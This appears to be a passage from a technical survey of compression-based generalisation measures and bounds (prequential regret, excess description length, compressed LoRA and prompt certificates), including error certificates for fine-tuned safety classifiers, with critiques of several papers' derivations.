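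The prequential code compresses poorly at first. A large network on CIFAR-10 predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but its early overconfident mistakes had added so many bits that the total length did not fall below that of the plain code until 5,000 images. Switching between several models during transmission reduces the extra length.

A code can rarely compress random labels by much. By a counting argument, it can save more than 11 bits on at most about one in a thousand sets of random labels, however many labels there are. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels with the Gaussian objective, the KL divergence fell to zero and the code length settled at that of the plain code. Dziugaite and Roy's optimisation started from a network that had already memorised its random labels, and it stalled long before reaching that point.

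### Regret and the information in the weights

The prequential code transmits the labels to someone who does not have the trained weights. Someone who does have them needs only the final model's loss on the same labels. Blier and Ollivier suggested reading the difference as the information that the weights contain about the data. Yang and colleagues call this difference the regret,

$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - L_{\text{final}},$$

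where $L_{\text{final}}$ is the training loss of the final model, summed over the labels. In the example with four "yes" labels, the final model gives "yes" a probability of 5/6, so $L_{\text{final}}$ is 1.05 bits and the regret is 1.27 bits.

Every bit of a prequential code encodes a label, so it is not obvious that the regret measures anything about the weights. Yang and colleagues prove a connection under one condition. Fix the inputs. Let $q_w(y)$ be the probability that the trained model assigns to the whole sequence of training labels $y$. Let $p(y|w)$ be the probability that the training labels were $y$, given that training produced the weights $w$. If $q_w(y) \ge p(y|w)$ for every pair of weights and labels that can occur together, then

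$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge I(y;w\,|\,x).$$

For randomised training, the right-hand side is the length of the weights after bits-back coding.

The proof starts from the condition, which implies that $R$ is at least $\log\frac{p(y|w)}{q_{\text{preq}}(y)}$, where $q_{\text{preq}}(y)$ is the probability that the prequential code assigns to the labels. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by the true probability $p(y)$ splits the logarithm into two terms. The first averages to the mutual information and the second to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{preq}})$, which is never negative.

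Yang and colleagues state that the condition fails when the model underfits, because $q_w(y)$ is then small. They say it also fails under strong memorisation, because the weights nearly identify the labels and $p(y|w)$ is close to one. They argue that it holds in the typical case between the two, where the model fits its labels almost perfectly and many different label sequences lead to the same weights.

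That case is impossible. For fixed weights, $q_w$ and $p(\cdot|w)$ are both probability distributions over label sequences, so each sums to one, and one can be at least as large as the other everywhere only if they are equal. If two label sequences are equally likely to have produced some weights, the condition requires the model to give each a probability of at least one half. A model that gives one of them a probability of 0.99 fails this condition because it can give the other at most 0.01.

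The theorem's conclusion can still hold without the condition. Writing out the averages gives an exact identity:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = I(y;w\,|\,x) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{preq}}) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|w)\,\|\,q_w\big).$$

The middle term is the learning overhead, the extra bits the sender needs because the model has not yet learned the true rule. The last term is the information in the weights that the model's predictions do not use. *When Thoughts Become Memory* splits the fall in a language model's loss in much the same way. The regret is at least the mutual information if and only if the learning overhead is at least the unused information.

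The average regret can be larger or smaller than the information the trained weight contains about the labels. If the four labels in the example are fair coin flips, the trained weight reveals how many were "yes", which is 2.03 bits of information. The average regret is only 0.99 bits, because the model treats the labels as independent and can't use an exact count.

For an ordinary network that fits its training data closely, the inequality probably holds. With deterministic training, the weights usually identify the labels, so the unused information is the final training loss, which is close to zero. But the mutual information is then the entropy of the labels given the inputs, which is the same for every network trained on the same data, so it cannot explain why some networks generalise better than others. For CIFAR-10 it is also small, because a photograph almost always determines its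 label, so nearly all of the regret is learning cost.

### The test on 540 networks

Yang and colleagues tested whether the regret predicts generalisation by training 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10. The networks covered 27 settings (three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes), with four random seeds and five samples of 15,000 images for each. The researchers supplied the labels in up to 40 blocks of geometrically increasing size, and started each round of training from the previous round's weights. They computed the correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap across networks with a training accuracy above 85%.

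The most direct competitor estimates the mutual information between the weights and the training data using SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. The table also includes whichever of the other measures has the best linear correlation. This measure combines the information in the weights with the information about the inputs in the network's internal activations.

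| Measure | Loss gap, Pearson | Error gap, Pearson | Loss gap, Spearman | Error gap, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Information in weights (SWAG) | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Weights and activations combined | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The regret has the highest correlation in every column. Its correlations are much higher than those of the Gaussian estimate, but the combined measure comes much closer. On the loss gap, the combined measure's Spearman rank correlations are only 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the regret's.

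Yang and colleagues took the competing values from a 2023 paper by Kawaguchi and colleagues and matched its settings and samples of images. The networks still differ, because one set was trained in 40 growing blocks and the other on all the images at once.

A bigger problem is that the regret contains the loss gap. Divide the regret by the number of labels $m$, then add and subtract the final model's test loss:

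$$\frac{R}{m} = \big(\text{average prequential loss} - \text{test loss}\big) + \big(\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}\big).$$

The second bracket is the loss gap. The regret can include this gap without a test set because the sender encodes each label with a network that has not yet trained on it. The last block holds about 12% of the images, and the network that predicts their labels has trained on the other 88%. This is close to ordinary validation, so a high correlation is unsurprising and gives little support to the theorem about mutual information.

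Yang and colleagues do not compare the regret with the obvious alternative of holding out 12% of the images and measuring the gap on them. Using the regret allows the final network to train on all the data, but the procedure takes about six times as much computation as training once, judging by the number of passes in each round.

In a second experiment with 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the correlations were again at least 0.9. Three networks had negative regret, so their regret cannot be an upper bound on any description length. All three had such strong weight decay that they classified fewer than a quarter of their training images correctly.

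The low correlation of the SWAG estimate is further evidence that Gaussians fitted to the weights give poor estimates of information. It is not evidence about the mutual information itself, which nobody has measured for these networks.

### Why the formal bound is vacuous

Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the regret. Suppose chance splits a pool of examples into $m$ for training and $n$ for testing. Let $e_{\text{train}}$ be the error on the training examples and $e_{\text{pool}}$ the error on the whole pool, both averaged over the randomness of training. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

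$$\mathrm{kl}(e_{\text{train}}\,\|\,e_{\text{pool}}) \le \frac1m\Big[\ln\binom{m+n}{m} + \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\delta} + \ln\frac{2\xi}{\delta}\Big],$$

where $\xi$ is a known quantity that depends only on $m$ and $n$. The first term arises because the prior is the distribution of trained weights given the training inputs, which depends on how the pool was split. To obtain a prior that does not depend on the split, the proof encodes the split along with the weights.

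With equal numbers of training and test examples, encoding the split takes about 1.39 nats per training example. If the training error is zero, the bound allows a pool error of up to 75%, even with no regret. But half of the pool is training examples, on which the model makes no errors, so the pool error cannot exceed 50%.

The bound excludes nothing, whatever the training error, the regret or the size of the test set. The number of possible splits is at least $((m+n)/m)^m$, so the first term is always at least $\ln\frac{m+n}{m}$ per training example. The left-hand side can never exceed that value, even if the model gets every test example wrong. A lookup table, for example, could answer correctly on the training examples and wrongly on all the others. Describing it requires only a list of the training examples, and the bound already allows for that list. The version for deterministic training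 has the same defect.

The regret term alone would also be a problem. At $\delta = 0.05$, the formula multiplies the regret by 40, so even a regret of only 0.047 nats per label, the length of Blier and Ollivier's code for MNIST, would make this term about 1.9 nats per example.

### Which rule a network learns

Prequential lengths are more useful for comparing rules. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised learner that chooses the rule with the smallest total of the bits needed to describe it and the extra bits that its imperfect predictions add for each label. Only the second part grows with the number of examples. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.3 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.1. The colour rule has the smaller total below 4,500 examples, and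 the shape rule has the smaller total above that.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones. The images also contained two unreliable clues, a colour that often matched the label and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. They used prequential coding to estimate the length of each rule. The colour rule is short, the shape rule is longer, and using the watermarks requires memorising the patterns. They report that the features used by real networks changed with the amount of data in the order predicted from the code lengths.

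More data can therefore make a model less robust if the added data makes it worthwhile to learn a long rule that holds only in the training environment. The same reasoning suggests that a small fine-tuning set may teach a shortcut even when all its labels are correct. However, the experiments used simple image classifiers trained from scratch.

### Excess description length

The regret subtracts the loss on the training labels, so it counts anything that the network has memorised. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Donoway, Joren and colleagues, subtracts the loss on new data instead:

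$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on a test set. The prequential length comes from the first pass of ordinary training, as the sum of each batch's loss just before the model trains on it. A developer can therefore compute the excess description length (EDL) from a training log and one evaluation on test data.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and encoding the labels during the first pass takes 300 bits. After several more passes, the model's loss is 0.1 bits per label on new data and 0.02 on the training data. The EDL is $300 - 100 = 200$ bits, and the regret is $300 - 20 = 280$ bits. The difference of 80 bits is the gap between the two losses times the number of labels. EDL leaves out this term, which is what made the regret correlate so well with the generalisation gap.

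Donoway and colleagues prove that the average EDL is never negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. They also show that the average EDL is zero for random labels. If the model starts out giving $k$ possible labels equal probability, each label takes $\log k$ to encode during the first pass, and the final model has an expected loss of at least $\log k$ on new data.

This argument assumes that the final model does no worse than $\log k$ either. A network that memorises random labels may also predict new labels confidently. If it gives a probability of 0.99 to one of two answers, and that answer is right half the time, its test loss is 3.33 bits per label. With 1,000 labels, the EDL is then about $-2{,}330$ bits. The paper allows for negative values when training continues too long, so the result of zero applies to training that stops before the model memorises the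 labels.

### What a single label can settle

Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 rules, and each gives a different answer to a question. The correct answer, or label, takes 10 bits to encode and leaves only one rule. If the question has two possible answers, each predicted by half the rules, the label takes 1 bit and leaves 512 rules. A label with $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible values therefore adds at most $\log|\mathcal{Y}|$ bits on average, and a few well-chosen labels can decide among many rules.

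Donoway and colleagues go further and argue that a yes-or-no label can provide many bits about the rule. Their reason, that the mutual information between label and rule can exceed the label's entropy, is wrong because mutual information is never larger than the entropy of either variable. A yes-or-no label could single out one of the 1,024 rules only if the other 1,023 all predicted the opposite. The learner would have given that label a probability of 1/1,024, so the label would take 10 bits to encode. It would rarely occur, and the average information over both possible answers is only about 0.011 bits.

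More important for fine-tuning, a small amount of information can greatly improve performance. If a pretrained model can already follow either of two rules perfectly but has no information about which one the task requires, one label is enough to identify the rule. The EDL is 1 bit, and the model's loss on every later question falls from 1 bit to zero.

Conversely, a low EDL does not rule out a large change in behaviour on rare inputs. For example, a new rule that saves 1 bit per answer but applies to 1% of inputs lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits.

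### An identity presented as a generalisation bound

Donoway and colleagues present one of their theorems as a generalisation bound. Let $L_0$ be the pretrained model's expected loss on new data, $\bar L$ the average expected loss over the first pass, and $L_{\text{end}}$ the final expected loss. The theorem states that

$$L_0 - L_{\text{end}} = (L_0 - \bar L) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EDL}]}{n}.$$

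The average EDL per example is by definition $\bar L - L_{\text{end}}$, so the right-hand side adds and subtracts $\bar L$. The equation therefore holds for any training procedure and gives no bound. Computing the EDL also requires the test loss, which a generalisation bound is supposed to predict.

The identity shows that EDL does not measure improvement. If the pretrained model in the example with 1,000 labels starts at 0.9 bits per label, fine-tuning reduces its loss by 0.8 bits per label, but the EDL per label is only 0.2. The other 0.6 bits are the difference between the starting loss and the average loss over the first pass. The faster a model learns, the smaller the share of its improvement that EDL includes.

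### How it differs from mutual information

EDL can be lower or higher than mutual information. A model that memorises 1,000 random yes-or-no labels holds 1,000 bits about them, but its EDL is zero or negative. A model that learns multiplication may have a large EDL, but $I(y;w\,|\,x)$ is zero because the questions determine the labels. EDL measures what a particular model learns from the labels, which people may already know.

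EDL can exceed the information the update can store. For example, an adapter with a single 16-bit weight might be trained at a learning rate so low that each of 1,000 labels takes a full bit to encode during the first pass. If later passes bring the test loss to zero, the EDL is 1,000 bits, but the update can hold at most 16. With a higher learning rate, the same final weight might have an EDL of 20 bits.

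Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm and recommend keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison. They say the dependence reflects real differences in how efficiently algorithms learn. That interpretation is reasonable, but the dependence means that EDL per weight is not literally the number of bits stored in each weight.

### Eliciting old abilities and teaching new ones

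Fine-tuning may improve a model by eliciting an ability it already had or by teaching it a new one. The distinction matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to unlock a dangerous ability that the model already has. Accuracy before fine-tuning does not show which is the case, since a model that never learned a skill and one that has it but fails to show it can score equally badly.

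*Bits That Count* (2026), the empirical companion to the paper on EDL, finds that elicitation requires orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models were Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model with 1 billion weights trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories.

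As the dataset grows, EDL per token falls steadily during elicitation, because the first examples supply most of what the model needs to know. During teaching, it rises at first. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise using a task with several separate components. If there are ten, and each example shows one at random, it takes 29 examples on average to cover them all. The final model still does badly on new data until its training examples cover most of the components, so each example adds more EDL as the examples come closer to covering them all.

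Learning the format of an answer can hide this pattern. A model quickly learns to begin answers with "The answer is", which adds EDL early on, even if the model has learned nothing about the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer.

The best evidence that these patterns reflect prior knowledge comes from first teaching a model a skill that the target task required, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. The target task then showed the pattern of elicitation instead of teaching, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. In another check, randomly permuting the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero. But EDL depends on the speed of learning, so these results show most directly that models learn familiar tasks faster.

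*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) restricts the number of weights that fine-tuning may change, which provides evidence that does not depend on the speed of learning. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If each weight has 16 bits, the update holds at most 160 to 1,600 bits. The choice of weights adds nothing to this limit because it is random and independent of the data.

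The lower figure is within the earlier budget of 289 bits for 10,000 examples and gives a mutual-information bound of 0.074 on the expected generalisation gap. However, "up to half" describes the most favourable results. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also finds that, across tasks and model families, a logistic curve fits how the share of the performance gap recovered varies with the number of trained weights. It suggests that this relationship might help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

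### When LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning

If a LoRA adapter can hold only a limited amount of information, LoRA should do worse than full fine-tuning on tasks that need more. *Bits That Count* reports that EDL predicts when this happens. According to Donoway and colleagues' preview of the results, performance degrades significantly when EDL is above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation, and more than 1 bit per trained weight for teaching.

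For an adapter with 40 million weights, these thresholds are 400,000 to 4 million bits for elicitation and more than 40 million bits for teaching. Five thousand yes-or-no labels fall far below both, because encoding them takes at most about 5,000 bits if the model starts out reasonably calibrated. Longer answers add bits faster. At 0.1 bits of EDL per token, a teaching task with 100-token answers would reach 40 million bits after 4 million examples.

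The teaching threshold is of the same order as the 2 to 3.4 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues measured in adapters trained to memorise, so it could plausibly reflect a storage limit. The elicitation threshold is harder to explain this way, because an adapter that can absorb more than 1 bit per weight during teaching should not reach its storage limit at 0.1 bits per weight during elicitation. Donoway and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to how little new structure elicitation requires. That explains why the total EDL is small, but not why a small total needs so many weights. A few trained weights may be able to store the necessary bits but not to change the model's behaviour as required. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of both thresholds open.

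Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reaches a similar practical conclusion without using EDL. LoRA does worse in settings that resemble pretraining, where very large datasets exceed the adapter's capacity, but datasets typical of later training stages fit comfortably. Thinking Machines adds that sufficient capacity does not guarantee that LoRA will learn as efficiently as full fine-tuning from the same data and computation. If LoRA learns more slowly, its EDL can be higher even at the same final test loss, so comparing the two methods' EDL per weight would partly reflect how fast each one learns.

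## Safety classifiers fine-tuned from language models: guarantees from compressed updates

A developer can compute the regret or the excess description length from a training run, but neither has given a useful guarantee about new data. Compressing the update itself works better, but only if the update is very small. The best example so far comes from safety classifiers, which companies use to judge whether a prompt and response are safe. Guardrail models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are language models built for this job, and a developer may fine-tune one to apply a different definition of "unsafe". Lamb and colleagues asked how high such a classifier's error rate on new exchanges could be, given only its errors on its training examples.

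### A prior over files

The Gaussian bounds cover a noisy copy of the network. Rounding the update makes the noise unnecessary, because the KL divergence for a single rounded update, stored as a file $h$, is $-\ln P(h)$, where $P$ is the prior. The guarantee then covers the model that the developer deploys.

The natural prior gives shorter files more probability. A file of $|h|$ bits can't have a probability of exactly $2^{-|h|}$, because there are $2^{80}$ files of 80 bits, and they alone would use up all the probability. The fix is to send the file's length first, so that the receiver knows where the file stops. With the code that Lamb and colleagues use for the length (the Elias delta code), the total is

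$$\ell(h) = |h| + \lfloor\log_2|h|\rfloor + 2\big\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2|h|\rfloor+1)\big\rfloor + 1 \text{ bits}.$$

For 80 bits this adds $6 + 4 + 1 = 11$ bits, for a total of 91. No complete codeword is now the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the probabilities $2^{-\ell(h)}$ sum to at most 1. The KL divergence is therefore at most $\ell(h)\ln 2$.

The guarantee has a short proof that does not need the PAC-Bayes theorem. For one file fixed in advance, a standard tail bound states that the training error $\hat L$ falls so far below the true error $L$ that $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L\,\|\,L) > \ln(1/\delta_h)/n$ with probability at most $\delta_h$. Give each file the share $\delta_h = \delta\,2^{-\ell(h)}$ of the total failure probability. The shares sum to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every file with $\hat L(h) \le L(h)$ satisfies

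$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(h)\,\|\,L(h)\big) \le \frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Lamb and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound that has $\ln\big((2+\sqrt{2n})/\delta\big)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$, which adds a few nats.

The file must contain all the sample-dependent information the receiver needs to rebuild the model. The frozen model and the decompression program don't count toward the file's size, because both parties have them beforehand. If the developer tried several settings and kept the best, the file must also record which one, which takes only 10 bits for a thousand settings.

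### From documents to tokens

Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers by compressing them heavily. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models.

The bound requires a loss with an upper limit, which a language model's usual loss lacks. The solution is to mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

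$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}}(x) + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

The loss then lies in an interval of width $\log_2\big(1 + (1-\alpha)V/\alpha\big)$. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the width is 18.1 bits, and mixing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits.

The 2023 paper also used a much shorter description than LoRA provides, because with LoRA alone the bound on how often the model's top prediction is wrong was vacuous. Its method, SubLoRA, fixes a random projection in advance and trains only a short vector $w$. The projection turns $w$ into the entries of the LoRA matrices, so the file only needs to hold a rounded, compressed $w$ and a random seed.

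These bounds counted each document as one data point, so the sample was small and the compression had to be severe. The models it left behind were variants of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the usual theorem does not apply. But take any fixed model and compare its loss on the actual next token with its expected loss given the text so far. Whatever came before, the difference averages zero. A running sum of such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift, much as Hoeffding's does for independent draws. For $m$ tokens and loss intervals of width $W$, the bound is

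$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Counting each token as a sample makes the penalty small enough to bound entire models. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bits each takes 140 billion bits. With the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber dataset and the interval of 18.1 bits, the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 for uniform guessing. If the same text were counted as documents of 1,000 tokens each, the penalty would be about 115 bits. Lotfi and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds for rounded models up to LLaMA2-70B, without changing how the models were trained.

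The resulting guarantee is weaker because the expected loss on the left is an average over contexts in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh, so it does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the next token is usually quite uncertain even in a familiar context, so a model can't do well on this measure just by reproducing its training text. They also estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. The correlation is reassuring, though it was likely to be high because larger GPT-2 models are better at nearly everything.

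Larger models do not necessarily have worse bounds. Lotfi and colleagues found that a smaller compressed size generally improved the bound, but some larger models had better bounds in comparisons across architectures. Finzi and colleagues argued in 2025 that bounds should tighten with scale if the training text grows with the model, partly because larger models lose less when rounded.

For a safety classifier, the bound counts only the bits needed to encode the fine-tuning update, because the starting model is fixed in advance. But each training example has only one label, so the sample size is the number of examples rather than the number of tokens.

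### Thirty-two numbers and one scale

To get short files, Lamb and colleagues used an existing method called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each frozen weight matrix, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size. Keeping the largest few gives $U\Sigma V^\top$, and the fine-tuned matrix is

$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

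The $P_i$ are small random matrices, generated from a seed and fixed during training. Training changes only the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which all the weight matrices in a layer share. With $u = 1$, training sets one number per layer, which determines how far the layer's weights move along a fixed random direction.

Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, so the update is 32 numbers. Rounded to 2 bits each, they take 64 bits. But rounding needs a scale, the size of one step, and the standard method stores a 16-bit scale for every layer. That adds 512 bits, for a total of 576, so almost 90% of the file describes how to read the other 10%. Lamb and colleagues' own contribution, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for all the layers. The file shrinks to $64 + 16 = 80$ bits. (The real files are slightly longer, because they also record the seed, the chosen settings and whether the file was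 compressed.)

With 2 bits, each number becomes $-1$, 0 or 1 times the scale, so each layer moves one step forward, one step back or not at all. The smallest scale that fits the largest number rounds every number less than a third of the largest in magnitude to zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore search for a smaller scale, which distorts a few large numbers but preserves more of the small ones. Across 60 adapters, rounding to 2 bits raised the loss on the training sample by an average of 0.125 with the scale set by the largest number and 0.065 with the scale found by the search.

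### A certificate for 3,000 examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a judge on 3,000 examples, the rounded judge makes errors on 15% of them, and the developer wants 95% confidence. The 80-bit file takes 91 bits with its length code, or 63.1 nats, and the confidence term adds 7.4. Dividing the total by 3,000 gives 0.0235. The largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.15\,\|\,p) \le 0.0235$ is 0.238, so the certified error is about 24%.

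The 576-bit file takes 592 bits, or 410 nats, to encode, and the same calculation gives 39%. Both files contain the same learned information, 32 rounded numbers, but the larger one uses its extra bits to store scales. The direct proof above, with its smaller confidence term, would improve the 80-bit certificate only to 23.5%.

Ordinary LoRA adapters are much too large to give a useful guarantee from a realistic number of labelled examples. A rank-1 adapter for the Llama Guard model with 1 billion weights compresses to about 810,000 bits at 2 bits per weight. If its training error were 15%, certifying an error of at most 24% on new data would take about 23 million labelled examples.

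The mutual information bound gives a similar result. An 80-bit file can contain at most 80 bits of information about its training data, well within the earlier budget of 289 bits for 10,000 examples. With 3,000 examples, the bound on the expected gap is 0.096.

The guardrail model before fine-tuning is a more demanding comparison. It does not depend on the 3,000 examples, so all of them can serve as a test set, and it needs no file. With an error of about 22%, it would get the same 24% certificate. Fine-tuning would have to reduce the error from 22% to 15% just to match that guarantee. The results tables of Lamb and colleagues do not give the models' errors before fine-tuning, so they do not show how often fine-tuning matched or improved on the original model's guarantee.

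### Five guardrail models on four benchmarks

The experiments used Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. The benchmarks were Egida, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails. Egida collects responses to attempts to get around a model's safety training, and OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts. The table gives the range over the five models. All the certificates hold with 95% confidence.

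| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified error, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The certificates on BeaverTails were within two percentage points of the test error, even though they were computed entirely from training data. In every combination of model, benchmark and loss, LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate and ordinary LoRA had a vacuous one.

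Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight, which seems generous. On Egida, the Qwen3Guard model with 4 billion weights made errors on 8.7% of test examples with LoRA and on 17.3%, about twice as many, with LoRA-GT, the certifiable version. Most of the loss came from training so few numbers rather than from rounding them.

The best precision depended on the amount of data. On the two small benchmarks, certificates were tightest on average at 2 bits per number. On the two large ones, they were tightest at 4 bits, because finer rounding lowers the training error and the extra bits barely loosen the certificates when the formula divides them by 29,000 or 300,000.

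The paper also certifies the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct answer (0 or 1). This matters if a developer sets a threshold on the probability. The Egida certificates, at 0.307 to 0.337, are below the maximum loss of 1 but worse than the 0.25 a developer could guarantee without a model by always answering 50%. The BeaverTails certificates are useful, at 0.129 to 0.160.

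Lamb and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the update matters more for the certificate than the size of the model. Ranking the adapter types by file length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate in 39 of 40 cases. The smallest and largest Qwen3Guard models had nearly equal certificates on BeaverTails, 17.4% and 16.9%. This is useful for certifying large judges, but it follows largely from the formula. The frozen weights add nothing to the complexity term, so a larger model can affect the certificate only through its training error and its number of layers.

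A safety team also needs to know what share of unsafe responses the judge misses, which the overall error rate does not show. If 20% of responses are unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe has an error rate of only 20%, so a certificate of 24% does not rule it out. The developer can certify the miss rate, but only the unsafe examples count towards that certificate. If 600 of the 3,000 examples are unsafe and the judge misses 15% of them in training, the certificate with the same 80-bit file is about 37%.

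### A Gaussian certificate for LoRA

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) claims to certify ordinary LoRA adapters with the Gaussian method. It reports bounds for rank-16 adapters on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on a scale where uniform guessing scores about 1. The bounds are all vacuous when $N$ counts documents (1.148, 1.117 and 1.071), but they fall to 0.918, 0.873 and 0.822 when $N$ counts tokens.

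That replacement needs an argument like the martingale one, since tokens in a document depend on each other and Guo's proof covers only a sample of $N$ documents. Another problem is that the proof sets the prior's variance from the norm of the trained adapter, which makes the prior depend on the data. This flaw alone would be easy to repair, because Dziugaite and Roy's grid of variances fixes it and adds about a dozen nats.

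The numerical errors are harder to fix. With Guo's choice of variance, the Gaussian formula gives a KL divergence of at least half a nat per trained weight. The adapter for the 7-billion-weight model has 8.4 million weights, so the divergence is at least 4.2 million nats. With 52,000 training documents, the penalty is then above 6, so the reported bound of 1.148 cannot come from this proof. A worked example in the same chapter evaluates $\sqrt{r(d+k)/N}$ at about 0.18 for $r = 16$, $d + k = 8{,}192$ and $N = 2{,}000$. The correct value is 8.1, or 65 with all 64 adapted matrices included, as the theorem requires. These certificates should not count as evidence that the Gaussian method works for LoRA at this scale.

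### Prompts as short files

A developer can also adapt a model by changing its prompt instead of its weights. The prompt is then the file, and a language model provides the prior, since it assigns a probability to any text. For a single prompt $h$, the KL divergence is $-\ln P(h)$, which is the language model's loss on the prompt.

Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error, using samples of around 10,000 images. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried it with 150 to 300 examples, to recognise hate speech in online comments. They made the prior more informative by conditioning the language model on a sentence that describes the task. Given that sentence, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" takes 17.4 nats (25 bits) to encode, less than a third of the adapter's 80 bits.

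This prompt had a test error of 11.2% and a certified error of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A search for accuracy alone produced a long prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. That prompt took 83 nats to encode, its bound was vacuous, and its test error was 14.1%, although the confidence intervals overlap. The certified error of the first prompt is barely better than a coin flip, partly because the formula that Madras and colleagues use is loose. For a sample of about 250, it gives 46.8%, while the Seeger–Langford form would give about 32%.

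The introductory sentence must not depend on the sample. Madras and colleagues wrote one by hand, which meets this requirement, and optimised another to make the successful prompts from an earlier search more probable. The 69.5% bound for the optimised sentence holds only if that search used different examples, or if the bound is calculated without the ones it used.

### Training on one bit at a time

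A developer can restrict the information that reaches an update during training, instead of compressing the update afterwards. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) do this with BBoxER in *Tuning without Peeking*. At each step, a search algorithm proposes a random change to the model. The developer runs the changed model on the whole dataset and returns to the algorithm only whether it did better than the best model so far. The algorithm receives no gradients, scores or examples.

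If the random seed is fixed in advance, the final model is a function of these answers. After $b$ steps there are at most $2^b$ possible final models, however many weights the search changes and however precisely it stores them. For $s$ examples and losses between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat L - L| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\cdot2^b\,e^{-2s\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is the file bound applied to a $b$-bit file that lists the answers. The update may contain 100,000 full-precision numbers, but it has a short description because anyone with the seed and the answers can rebuild it.

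Labiad and colleagues tuned models on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. They consider 100 to 150 steps permissible for a sample of that size. The formula guarantees a gap of at most 8.5 percentage points after 150 steps, at 95% confidence. In one series of experiments, 150 steps raised average test accuracy over five runs from 80.0% to 82.9% for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and from 55.0% to 55.2% for the base version of Llama 3.1-8B. The largest gain in single runs with other settings was 7 points, with 300 steps.

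Here too, the baseline is the model before fine-tuning. The same inequality with $b = 0$ bounds its gap at 1.6 points. Tuning for 150 steps therefore raises the guaranteed accuracy only if it improves training accuracy by more than about 7 points, and the average gains were well below that. Labiad and colleagues can also use the method to prove that, because so little information about the training data reaches the final model, the model cannot be used to identify its training set among more than $2^b$ candidates. The method is slow because each bit requires a full pass over the dataset.

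### What a held-out set gives more cheaply
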